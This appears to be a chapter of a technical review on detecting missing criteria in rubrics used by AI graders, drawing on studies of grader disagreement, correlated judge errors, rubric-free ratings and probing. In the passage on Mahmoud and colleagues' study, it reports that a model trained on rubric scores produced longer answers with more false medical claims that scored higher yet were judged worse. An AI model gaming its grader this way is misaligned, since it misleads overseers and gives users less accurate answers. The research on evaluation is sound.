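The last column is the most useful for finding faults in the specification. When five answers take very different approaches, at least one should normally comply, so if the graders flag all five, the specification may be flawed. The graders flagged all five answers in 9.7% of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed most and 0.7% of those where they disagreed least.

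Disagreement therefore helps locate trouble, although even where it was highest, at least one answer passed in nine out of ten scenarios. The researchers read examples to find out what was wrong but did not count how often each fault occurred. Some scenarios exposed contradictions in the specification, which requires models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid helping with harm. It doesn't list every risky subject, so both helping and refusing could break a rule. Other scenarios exposed vague wording. When two models took opposite positions on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, the graders found that both had failed to take "an objective point of view", a phrase that may have no agreed meaning on such a question.

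These faults are mostly unstated trade-offs and loose wording, as expected, since the researchers built every scenario around a conflict between two values. In the case most like a coverage gap, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested legal ways of staying safe and others offered nothing. The graders found all these very different answers compliant, although some were plainly more useful. Decisions A and B have the same pattern of an important difference and identical verdicts.

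The graders passed all five answers in 17.9% of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, so this combination isn't rare. It doesn't always indicate a gap, because whoever wrote the specification may be happy for models to differ in tone or emphasis. Someone has to look at the difference and decide whether it matters.

Comparing answers also fails when every model makes the same choice. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The graders flagged every refusal because, under the specification, models should present views from any part of the spectrum of opinion. Whether or not the graders were right, disagreement was low, so a pipeline that used disagreement alone would have missed this case.

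### Comparing several attempts at one decision

To compute $D$, someone has to choose which values to score, and the hospital can't score its agents on revocability before anyone has thought of it. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having a model compare several attempts at the same task directly and look for differences that no criterion addresses.

In one example, a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet, and the rubric checks that the column exists, that the sums are right and that the other sheets haven't changed. One attempt uses formulas, while another calculates the same numbers and pastes them in. Both pass every criterion, but the pasted totals will be wrong as soon as someone edits the data. A reader might not notice this omission from the rubric alone, but it is fairly obvious when the two attempts are compared.

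In the full method, agents attempt the task, a grader records a verdict and its evidence on each criterion for each attempt, and another model lists the important differences between attempts that didn't affect any verdict. A different model then edits the rubric, for example by adding a criterion. The agents should vary in ability and approach, because uniformly strong attempts reveal almost as little as uniformly weak ones.

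Hasanbeig and colleagues tested this on 259 spreadsheet tasks. Using attempts from three different models changed 29 of the rubrics, and using a single attempt changed 30, but only nine rubrics changed under both methods. On 27 tasks where the three models' attempts had led to a repair, the share of required fixes that the rubric covered rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. Repairs from a single attempt brought no such gain. Reviewing agents examined 19 of the 20 rubrics that only the three-model method had changed, and judged 11 improved, four worse and four neither.

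This is some of the most relevant evidence so far because the method looks specifically for missing criteria, but it is preliminary. Models did the reviewing, and the researchers checked the repaired rubrics on the same attempts that had prompted the repairs. A repair could also make a rubric worse, for example by accepting a mistake that all three models had made.

For the delegation contract, the hospital could ask agents from three companies to draft the terms. If one draft allows revocation within 30 days and another doesn't allow it at all, both memos score 1.0, but comparing the drafts reveals a difference that no criterion covers. If the supplier offers only one standard contract and all three agents accept it, the drafts match and the comparison misses the gap in the rubric. The hospital could reduce this risk by telling one agent to negotiate harder terms.

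### Several graders on the same answer

Graders can also disagree about a single answer. In the stress test, pairs of the three graders agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of 5,000 answers. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers and the other two each flagged about 36%, though no grader was always the strictest.

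Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the specification, not from carelessness. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The grader o3 passed the response because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. The specification requires factual accuracy but doesn't make clear whether an accurate answer can omit important facts. The specification's writers can use disagreements like this to find the exact phrase that needs work.

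However, model graders don't always disagree where the rules are unclear. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. All had the question, the official grading regulation and a model answer. In three of the answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the deciding section of the law. The regulation gives 0 to 1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but doesn't specify how to classify this omission.

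One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Of the 26 models, 22 had an average score in or near the more generous range, three fell between the two ranges, and only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.3, came close to the strict examiner. The models hadn't overlooked the omission, since the three that the researchers studied more closely named the missing section in every explanation.

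Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for those three models. Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. So the gap in the regulation showed up as disagreement among the examiners but not among the models. A developer who chose a model for its agreement with the average examiner would make the gap even harder to detect, because that rule would reject a model that took the strict view.

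The evidence is thin, with only three answers to one question and one dissenting examiner. The regulation also mentions the quality of reasoning, so this is closer to an undefined boundary than to a missing criterion. But the non-reasoning graders in TradeoffBench showed a similar shared default when they fell back on the majority rule that their instructions banned. Pan and colleagues also found that none of the models chose consistently when each answer won on the same number of criteria, which left no majority to follow. Different models may well fill gaps in a rubric in the same way.

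### How much information ten graders provide

Agreement among ten graders looks like strong evidence, but its strength depends on whether they make mistakes independently. Let $r$ be the average correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one grader's mistakes reveal nothing about another's, and 1 if they always go wrong on the same cases. If $n$ graders each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average is

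$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr).$$

An average of $m$ independent graders would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of graders,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of $r \approx 0.21$ among ten graders (five small open-weight models, each with two prompts). The effective number of independent graders is therefore $n_{\text{eff}} = 10/(1 + 9 \times 0.21) \approx 3.5$. Adding more graders like these would help very little, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/r$, or about 4.8. Ignoring the correlation can also change a conclusion. In up to 28% of comparisons between two sets of responses, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, but a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

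Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Graders | Number | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
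| Six frontier and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

Graders from different companies still tend to make the same mistakes. The three frontier models were right 91 to 93% of the time on average, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. Mixing strong and weak models reduced the correlation more, but on that test the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than the three frontier models' vote. Hossain and colleagues warn that $n_{\text{eff}}$ describes the loss of information in an average and doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. If a few graders share a weakness, majority decisions can get worse even while the correlation falls.

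In Kohli's experiment, nine models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, measured against the majority human label. If the models had been independent, the error rate would have been about 0.02%. Every model was wrong on 51 items, though not always with the same answer. Disagreement was still informative, since the models' majority vote was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one model dissented.

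Changing the prompts and raising the temperature left the effective number almost unchanged, and having the models reason step by step reduced it to 1.9. Panels of people had an effective number roughly twice as high as the models', on an estimate that treats the people as interchangeable. Some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, because the sample included many items on which people disagreed. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number for the nine models was only 2.7.

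Graders can share errors even when they work in different ways. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave the same criteria to ordinary language models and to Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven collections of human-rated work and checked how three language models had judged the same cases. The language models had repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. So asking a second grader to confirm a cheap grader's confident verdicts may add little protection.

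Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the criteria given to the models left out. For a set of learners' essays, 36.3% of the human raters' grades were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% for Jev and each of the three language models. If the missing conventions explain this gap, Jev and the language models agreed with one another partly because they all lacked the same information. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the errors, and it can't fully account for the gap, because the Decider read the same criteria and in one format did about as well on the essays as the human raters.

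### Graders with the same rubric share its omissions

All these figures measure shared mistakes, but a rubric can have a coverage gap even when no grader makes a mistake. Suppose the hospital found ten excellent graders whose rare errors were independent. The formula would count them as ten, but they would still almost always give the memo for decision B six ones. Their agreement would show at most that they applied the listed criteria correctly, and would be no evidence that the list is complete. To get that evidence, the hospital would have to ask the graders a different question or use graders who haven't seen the rubric.

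Disagreement appears only if some graders read revocability into a criterion such as "frame". Suppose each grader has a one-in-five chance of doing so for B. If ten graders interpret the criterion independently, the chance that at least one fails the memo is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. If they all read it the same way, the chance stays at 20%. Real graders are presumably somewhere in between, and the Thai exam suggests that models may be closer to 20%.

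If each grader has a one-in-five chance of dissenting, a typical panel of ten would have two dissenters, and a majority vote would discard their verdicts and give B a perfect score. The pipeline should therefore keep the minority verdicts and their explanations, but it can't send every dissent to a reviewer. If each grader gets 2% of its verdicts wrong, the chance that ten graders mark six criteria on a routine glove order without an error is $0.98^{60}$, or about 30%, so about 70% of these orders would be flagged. Requiring two dissents on the same criterion would remove most of these false alarms but would also miss some gaps.

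### Rewriting the clauses that graders dispute

A developer who finds that graders disagree about a clause may want to have a model rewrite the clause until they agree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether this improves the grading.

They split existing rubrics into small clauses, had five models grade a development set, and recorded how often each pair of graders disagreed on each clause. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the most disputed clauses, using the cases the graders had disagreed on and the reasons they gave. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other clauses under the same instructions. The researchers used human ratings only to judge the result.

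On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among graders (Krippendorff's alpha) by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). The gain was 0.074 higher than the control's, so choosing the disputed clauses mattered. But agreement with the experts barely changed. Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two raters rank things, changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). The procedure had no clear effect on either kind of agreement in two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of general dialogue. In the medical data, the rewritten clauses applied to only 15% of the test cases, so a real effect would have been hard to see.

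On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting the control clauses, though none of the differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers attribute this to the editor having no information about which of several readings the experts intended, so it may pick the wrong one, and the graders then converge on it. They recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

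The experiment didn't test whether an editor could repair coverage gaps, since the editor was instructed not to introduce new requirements. If some graders had been failing memos over revocability, such an editor could have made "frame" precise by limiting it to the purpose, scope and assumptions. All the graders would then pass B, agreement would rise, and the hospital would lose its only sign of the gap.

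### Working out why graders disagree

Most disagreement probably has nothing to do with gaps in the rubric. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physicians' verdicts on whether chatbot responses met medical criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Differences in their leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, including how each physician reacted to it and any inconsistency from one moment to the next. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

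The odds that graders disagreed were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the disagreement, and the researchers could predict disputed cases from the text only slightly better than chance. If a hospital sent every dispute to a reviewer, the reviewer would therefore see many borderline cases and few missing criteria.

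In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) distinguish three situations that can arise when someone chooses between two responses using the principles developers train models on. The principles may all favour the same response, they may conflict, or none of them may favour either. The researchers call the last situation indifference, and Decisions A and B are an example of it. They also point out that making principles more specific can reduce conflict but increase indifference. Rubric writers face the same problem. Replacing "the contract terms are appropriate" with precise rules on price and delivery would settle many arguments but leave revocation uncovered.

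According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), that research found conflict or indifference in a surprisingly large share of training data. It also found that annotators sometimes disagreed even when the principles clearly favoured one response, so disagreement alone can't show which situation a case is in. The hospital would have to look at how the graders disagree.

| Cause | What the hospital would see | Remedy |
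|---|---|---|
| Random variation | A grader changes its own verdict when it marks the memo again | More samples or a steadier grader |
| Vague wording | Graders hold to their verdicts and define a word in the criterion differently | A definition or examples from the rubric's authors |
| Different values | Graders agree about the wording and the facts but want different outcomes | A decision by the hospital about what it wants |
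| Coverage gap | A grader fails the memo over something that no criterion names | A new criterion |

Repeating the grading is the easiest way to check a disagreement, which may disappear if one of the graders is inconsistent. Random variation differs widely between models. When Han and Kim's graders scored the same summaries three times, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its score in about 2% of the comparisons between runs and GPT-6 Luna in about 25%.

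Differences in values are harder to recognise, partly because they resemble differences in how graders read the rubric. Zhang and colleagues found that where the specification left room for judgement, Claude models more often put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. A panel drawn from several companies could split the same way on any decision that involves choosing between caution and savings. People also apply the listed criteria differently, even before anyone considers a missing one. Pan and colleagues predicted each person's overall choice in 2,707 comparisons of chatbot responses from scores on the criteria. The predictions were wrong 0.6% of the time when they used the person's own scores, and 28.8% when they used the average of other people's.

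Suppose ten graders mark the memo for B, and four fail it on "frame". The hospital reruns each of the four several times. One passes the memo on most tries, so its first verdict was probably noise. Another's explanation is that "scope" should list the affected suppliers, which is a complaint about wording. The other two give as their reason that the hospital can't take the authority back. The hospital then changes only the revocation clause, so that the memo describes decision A. Both of these graders pass the revised memo, which is good evidence of a gap.

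The last step matters because a grader's explanation may not match its verdict, and changing the clause tests what the verdict depends on. In a trial run of Han and Kim's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed a criterion and then marked the criterion as met.

Adding a criterion for revocability may create a new disagreement. Some graders might accept 90 days' notice while others insist on 30. That disagreement would come from a difference of values or an undefined boundary, and the hospital could settle it by choosing a number.

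## Comparing the rubric score with a judgment made without the rubric

Graders that read the same six criteria can all miss revocability because the criteria direct their attention elsewhere. A grader that reads only the memo may notice that the hospital can never take back the authority in decision B, and can then rate the decision poorly whatever its rubric score. This overall assessment, made without seeing the rubric, is a rubric-free judgment. A pipeline can compare it with the rubric score and investigate when the two are far apart.

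### How the comparison works

The comparison has five steps.

1. One grader applies the six criteria, and the pipeline computes the rubric score $R$.
2. A second grader reads the memo and the hospital's original request, but not the criteria, and rates the whole decision from 0 to 1. Call this rating $H$.
3. The pipeline checks whether $|R - H|$ exceeds a threshold $t$. If not, it stops here.
4. The second grader, still without the rubric, gives the main reason for its rating, quotes the relevant passage of the memo, and says what change would have altered the rating most.
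5. A third grader reads this reason alongside the criteria. It either quotes the criterion that covers the reason or answers "none", and "none" raises a flag.

Suppose the hospital runs this on past purchases and finds that $|R - H|$ exceeds 0.35 for 5% of them, so it sets $t = 0.35$. The ratings below are invented.

| Decision | Rubric score | Rubric-free rating | Difference | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
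| C: reorder gloves | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Nothing |
| A: grant authority, revocable in 30 days | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Nothing |
| B: grant authority, irrevocable | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | The second grader must give a reason |

For B, the second grader quotes the termination clause, says the hospital cannot end the arrangement, and adds that a 30-day exit would have raised its rating most. No criterion mentions any of this, so the pipeline flags B. The argument from identical verdicts doesn't apply here, because $H$ is not calculated from them. The method can also find gaps in familiar decisions, such as buying an infusion pump that only its manufacturer can repair.

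The comparison doesn't flag A, although the rubric has the same gap there, so the hospital won't learn about the gap until its agent writes a memo like B. The hospital could avoid this by showing the second grader both versions and asking which is better. If the grader clearly prefers A while the rubric scores them equally, the rubric probably lacks a criterion that matters to both versions. This also avoids comparing a grader's 0.85 with a formula's 1.0, which may not mean the same thing. But the hospital needs two versions to compare, perhaps drafts by different agents like those Hasanbeig and colleagues used.

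Medical schools have long made a similar comparison in practical exams, where examiners fill in a checklist and also give an overall grade. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* notes that checklists often fail to capture why a student did badly, while overall ratings can be subjective and biased. In *Holistic rubric vs. analytic rubric for measuring clinical performance levels*, the correlation between checklist and overall scores was 0.75 in one exam, meaning that one score accounts for about 56% of the variation in the other, and 0.69 in another exam. Those examiners also had a rubric for the overall grade, so it wasn't fully rubric-free. Still, the result suggests that moderate differences are normal, and that with a low threshold the hospital would have to investigate many ordinary decisions.

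### A model that won with the rubric and lost without it

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the best evidence that judgments made without a rubric are informative. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical questions. The reward was the rubric score given by GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of their two training graders. They then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts.

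When these three graders used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. A majority of graders chose a winner both times on 432 prompts. On 304 of these (70%), the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it, while the reverse happened on only eight.

The rubric-free graders also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions.

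| Dimension | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

To find out why, Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify the 12,956 criteria in the rubrics for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about avoiding something, such as false statements, carried only 8.6%. During training, answers met more of the inclusion criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the avoidance criteria (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The answers also became almost three times as long and contained more incorrect claims.

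They attribute this to rubric writers finding it much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. This seems right, and it also applies to the hospital's rubric, whose six criteria are all things the memo should include. But the evidence is correlational, since they didn't change the rubrics and retrain the model.

The pattern was weaker when they tested the same model on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. These rubrics gave 22.5% of their weight to avoiding something. Among prompts with a clear winner both with and without the rubric, the trained model won with it and lost without it on 33%. Its overall rating fell by only 0.24. This fits their explanation, although the questions differed as well as the rubrics.

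The "rubric-free" graders did have some guidance. Their instructions listed the five dimensions in the table and described what different ratings meant. The graders also had to pay special attention to factual correctness, count false claims, and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Training had produced longer answers with more errors, so part of the 78.4% may come from these instructions. A grader asked only "which answer is better?" might have preferred the original model less often. But a doctor would presumably want false medical claims to count heavily.

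The experiment shows that the rubrics as a group left out or undervalued important parts of quality, but it doesn't test whether the comparison can find a gap in a particular case. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't have the graders give a reason for each preference and then check it against that prompt's rubric. Some of the harm may also have come from the weights, because the rubrics did include criteria for correctness, which carried 3.6% of the total weight. A detector that flagged every prompt where the two judgments disagreed would have flagged about 70% of prompts. That is a good reason to revise the whole collection of rubrics, but it wouldn't show which criterion to add to which rubric.

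The 70% is probably also higher than the hospital would see in ordinary grading. Training rewards a model for raising its score, even when the answer doesn't improve, so it tends to produce cases where the score and the quality differ. An agent that has never trained on the hospital's rubric hasn't been rewarded for raising its score on it.

### Other reasons for a difference

A large difference between the two judgments can come from bias in the rubric-free grader. Chen and colleagues list systematic bias and the lack of a clear reason for each score among the main weaknesses of overall scoring. A grader might rate a memo highly because it is long and confident, or poorly because it is short. Rubrics became popular partly because they reduce these problems, so it may seem odd to check a rubric against a judgment made without one.

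But the comparison doesn't require the rubric-free rating to be more accurate than the rubric score, because the rating only prompts a question and never becomes the grade. If the second grader gives a low rating because the memo is short, the hospital can read that reason and ignore it. Steps four and five therefore protect fairly well against biases that cause false alarms.

They don't protect against biases that hide a gap. If B's memo is so well written that the second grader gives it 0.80, the difference is only 0.20 and nobody asks for a reason. The hospital could reduce this risk by having a model rewrite each memo in a plain, standard format before the second grader reads it, as long as the rewrite keeps every contract term.

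The rubric-free grader also needs to be good at judging the decision itself. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that removing a rubric's criteria and levels had no measurable effect on reliability as long as the graders still had the official answer. It concludes that when graders have neither the rubric nor the answer, grading becomes much like answering the question, and their own ability matters again. That conclusion is less certain because the questions without rubrics were mostly free-form writing, which may be harder to grade consistently anyway. But a purchasing decision has no official answer, so it seems sensible for the hospital to use its strongest model as the second grader, even if a cheaper one can apply the criteria.

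Two different models may also disagree simply because one is stricter. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes training runs that used two graders and set aside the responses on which they disagreed. This removed about a quarter of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of them. In the cases the paper describes, the criteria were explicit, but one grader applied them more strictly than the other. For example, one response to a physiology question named the correct hormone but left out a process that an essential criterion required, and the graders penalised this to different degrees.

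The hospital can easily correct a constant difference in strictness by measuring it on past purchases and subtracting it. Alternatively, it can use the same model for both roles, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel. But then a consideration that the model tends to overlook will be missing from both judgments, and even models from different companies share many errors.

A difference can also come from the weights. Suppose the hospital had included a criterion on revocation but given it a weight of only 0.3, and each of the other six a weight of 1.0. B would fail that criterion and still score $6/6.3 \approx 0.95$. The comparison would still show a large difference from 0.30, but in step five the third grader would quote the revocation criterion instead of answering "none". Aich and colleagues recommend the same calculation for finding bad weights.

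If the covering criterion has a reasonable weight and the first grader marked it as met, the verdict may be wrong. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, separate errors in a score into those from the choice of criteria, which include omitted requirements, and those from the verdicts. In their method, an agent reads a software project's code and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria for a change to it, and a model then grades proposed changes without running them. They compared the scores with software test results on 7,291 proposed changes. Within a task, a change that passed the tests outscored one that failed about 83% of the time on average.

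When Gerek and colleagues examined disagreements between scores and tests, they found mistakes in the criteria and the verdicts, but also tests that didn't match the task, so sometimes the score was right and the outside check was wrong. Hasanbeig and colleagues found a similar problem with spreadsheets. Their reviewing agents examined 19 rubric repairs, and the benchmark's reference solution was wrong on 11 of the tasks. There is no more reason to assume a rubric-free rating is correct than a test suite or a reference solution, so the hospital shouldn't change a rubric just because the two judgments disagree.

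### Searching for gaps before using the rubric

The hospital can have a model write a bad memo on purpose instead of waiting for its agent to write one. It can then check that the memo meets every criterion and see what a reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric thinks of it. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) includes two searches of this kind, called probes, in a pipeline that writes and improves rubrics without human labels.

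In negative probing, a model reads the task and the current rubric and writes the weakest plausible response that still satisfies every criterion. It is told to be vague, shallow or incomplete wherever the criteria allow, while still sounding like a normal answer. A separate reviewer sees only the task and the response, and lists specific defects. Another model call then compares these defects with the rubric and writes new criteria for the valid ones that the rubric doesn't already cover.

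Completeness probing works the same way but starts with a good response. A model writes the best answer it can while satisfying every criterion, and the reviewer looks for anything important that is still missing. This can reveal information that the rubric's writers never thought to request, whereas a weak response helps find faults that the rubric fails to penalise.

The call that writes the new criteria has rules to prevent bad ones. It must skip defects that matter only to that one response. It must also check whether a correct response could fail the new criterion or an incorrect one could pass it, and reconsider the criterion if so. The hospital would find this last rule hard to follow strictly, since a decision with a good exit clause can still be bad for other reasons.

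For the hospital, the writer would get the six criteria and a request to cut supply costs by letting an outside agent renegotiate contracts. A contract with no exit is one fairly obvious way to make the decision worse without failing any of the criteria. The reviewer might object to it, depending on the instructions. Tkachenko and colleagues tell their reviewer to look for relevant legal and operational risks, but not to raise scenarios the user didn't describe or optional advice that wouldn't change the answer. The request doesn't mention leaving the contract, so a cautious reviewer might say nothing. The second instruction prevents many trivial findings, but the hospital would probably want to relax it for large commitments.

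The probes also find only problems that arise in the task they start from. If the hospital ran them on glove orders, they would be unlikely to reveal a missing right to revoke. The hospital would therefore need to rerun them whenever the scope check finds an unfamiliar kind of decision.

### What the probes added

Tkachenko and colleagues tested their pipeline on four collections of tasks with expert-written rubrics. For each task, they ranked responses from eight models twice, once with the generated rubric and once with the expert rubric, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows the average correlation after each step of the first round, and each row includes all the changes above it.

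| Step | Criteria per rubric | Correlation with expert ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best of five drafts | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Add useful criteria from the other drafts | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Add any explicit request that the rubric misses | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Add what the negative probe finds | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Add what the completeness probe finds | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Remove misleading or shallow criteria | 26.7 | 0.408 |

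A second round raised the correlation to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. Tkachenko and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter model with each method's rubrics. On new HealthBench prompts, graded with the physicians' criteria, the model trained with Tkachenko and colleagues' rubrics scored 0.739, and the model trained with the competing method's rubrics scored 0.708.

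The correlation rose most after negative probing, and it rose on all four collections. The largest improvement was on finance and law questions, from 0.417 to 0.471. The correlation rose less after completeness probing, and it fell slightly on everyday consumer tasks. Checking the rubric against the explicit requests in the prompt made no difference on average. This suggests that the omissions that were useful to find were mostly things the prompt didn't mention, just as a request to cut costs wouldn't mention revocation.

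These figures don't show exactly how much each probe contributes. The researchers added the steps in one fixed order and didn't run the full pipeline with one probe removed, so a later step might have found some of the criteria credited to an earlier one. The final correlation is also modest. Because the standard is an expert rubric, a criterion the experts also missed would get no credit. On a separate set of human preferences, scoring with the finished rubrics identified the preferred response 59.8% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the next best method, a difference too small to mean much.

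New criteria can also make a rubric worse. In one example, a user asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough for a friend whose throat is swelling after eating peanuts. The pipeline added a criterion against stating with certainty that the friend has anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. This penalised an answer that said so plainly, although the physicians' rubric scored that answer above a more cautious one. After this and three other additions, the correlation with the physicians' ranking fell from 0.613 to 0.420. It rose to 0.925 once the pipeline removed the misleading and shallow criteria. The harmful criterion came from one of the rejected drafts, not from a probe. In another example, about lidocaine in a Nigerian village, the pipeline kept all five criteria that the probes had added.

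The removal step is riskier for the hospital. In the peanut example, it also deleted a criterion against telling the user they could safely manage the situation at home, because even a weak answer could pass it. Tkachenko and colleagues reasonably point out that a rubric can't list every unlikely mistake. But a criterion on revocation could be removed for the same reason, since every glove order would pass it, even though it would matter for the rare contract that fails. Hasanbeig and colleagues warn against deleting a criterion just because every attempt passes it, since it may be a necessary safety requirement.

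### Choosing which omissions matter

A search like this can produce far more criteria than a rubric can use. Tkachenko and colleagues combined all five of their drafts, which gave an average of 103 criteria per task and a correlation of 0.402. Their finished rubrics had about 32 criteria per task and did better.

In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) measured how hard it is to find criteria separately from how hard it is to choose among them. Their tasks were legal reviews of companies and suppliers, for which legal professionals had written detailed rubrics. One task was to write a memo on a vendor from eight documents, including a draft contract and internal emails. The researchers developed their method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others, each with 58 to 73 expert criteria.

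The system searches the documents in several ways. One process proposes criteria freely, another goes through the contract provisions one by one, a third follows each person or company across the documents, and a fourth checks whether the analysis reflects each stated fact. A final process adds missing details to the candidates. This produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, which together matched 87.6% of the experts' criteria on average.

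The system then had to choose the best candidates without seeing the expert rubric. It ranked them by their average similarity to their five closest neighbours in the pool, assuming that a recurring idea is probably important. For comparison, the researchers built a selector that could see the expert rubric and always picked the candidate that matched the most criteria not yet covered. This selector is useless in practice, because anyone with the expert rubric wouldn't need to generate one, but it shows what the candidates contained.

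| Candidates kept | Expert criteria matched by automatic ranking | Matched by the selector that saw the expert rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.445 |
| 30 | 0.243 | 0.816 |
| 60 | 0.349 | 0.876 |
| 100 | 0.531 | 0.876 |
| 200 | 0.722 | 0.876 |

The 60 candidates selected by the automatic ranking matched 0.349 of the expert criteria, while a different 60 from the same pool would have matched 0.876. Karkehabadi and colleagues explain that several versions of one common idea can all rank highly and use up places, while an important idea that appears only once ranks low. In the hospital's case, a dozen ways of saying "compares prices" would probably rank above a single candidate about revoking authority.

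This is partly a failure of one simple ranking method. When the researchers asked the same model to write a rubric in a single call, it matched 78.2% of the expert criteria, averaged over the three types of task, so a model can apparently choose criteria much better than the ranking did, though its lists may have been long. But two attempts to have a model prune the candidate pool both removed useful criteria and left a worse balance of relevant and irrelevant ones than no pruning. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only four test tasks, and the model that generated the criteria also judged whether they matched, with no human check.

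New ways of searching for candidate criteria helped much more than generating more of the same. Adding the search through contract provisions raised the share of expert criteria matched by 10 percentage points, while all the attempts to generate more candidates along existing lines added at most 1.5. A hospital looking for missing criteria for its contracts could therefore have a model go through a sample contract clause by clause and describe what would happen if each clause were different. That search would include the termination clause even if nobody had thought of revocability.

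The rubric-free rating could then help choose among the candidates. For each one, the hospital would change only the relevant detail of the memo and have the second grader rate both versions without seeing the rubric. In our invented example, changing the revocation clause moves the rating from 0.85 to 0.30, while changing the colour of the glove boxes should barely move it. The size of the change ranks candidates by how much they affect the quality of a decision, so one that came up only once can still rank first. Karkehabadi and colleagues didn't test such a ranking, and it would depend on the second grader understanding the contract. A grader that finds no problem with a permanent commitment would give both versions 0.85, which would rank revocability as low as the colour of the boxes.

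## Sending flagged cases to human reviewers and revising the rubric

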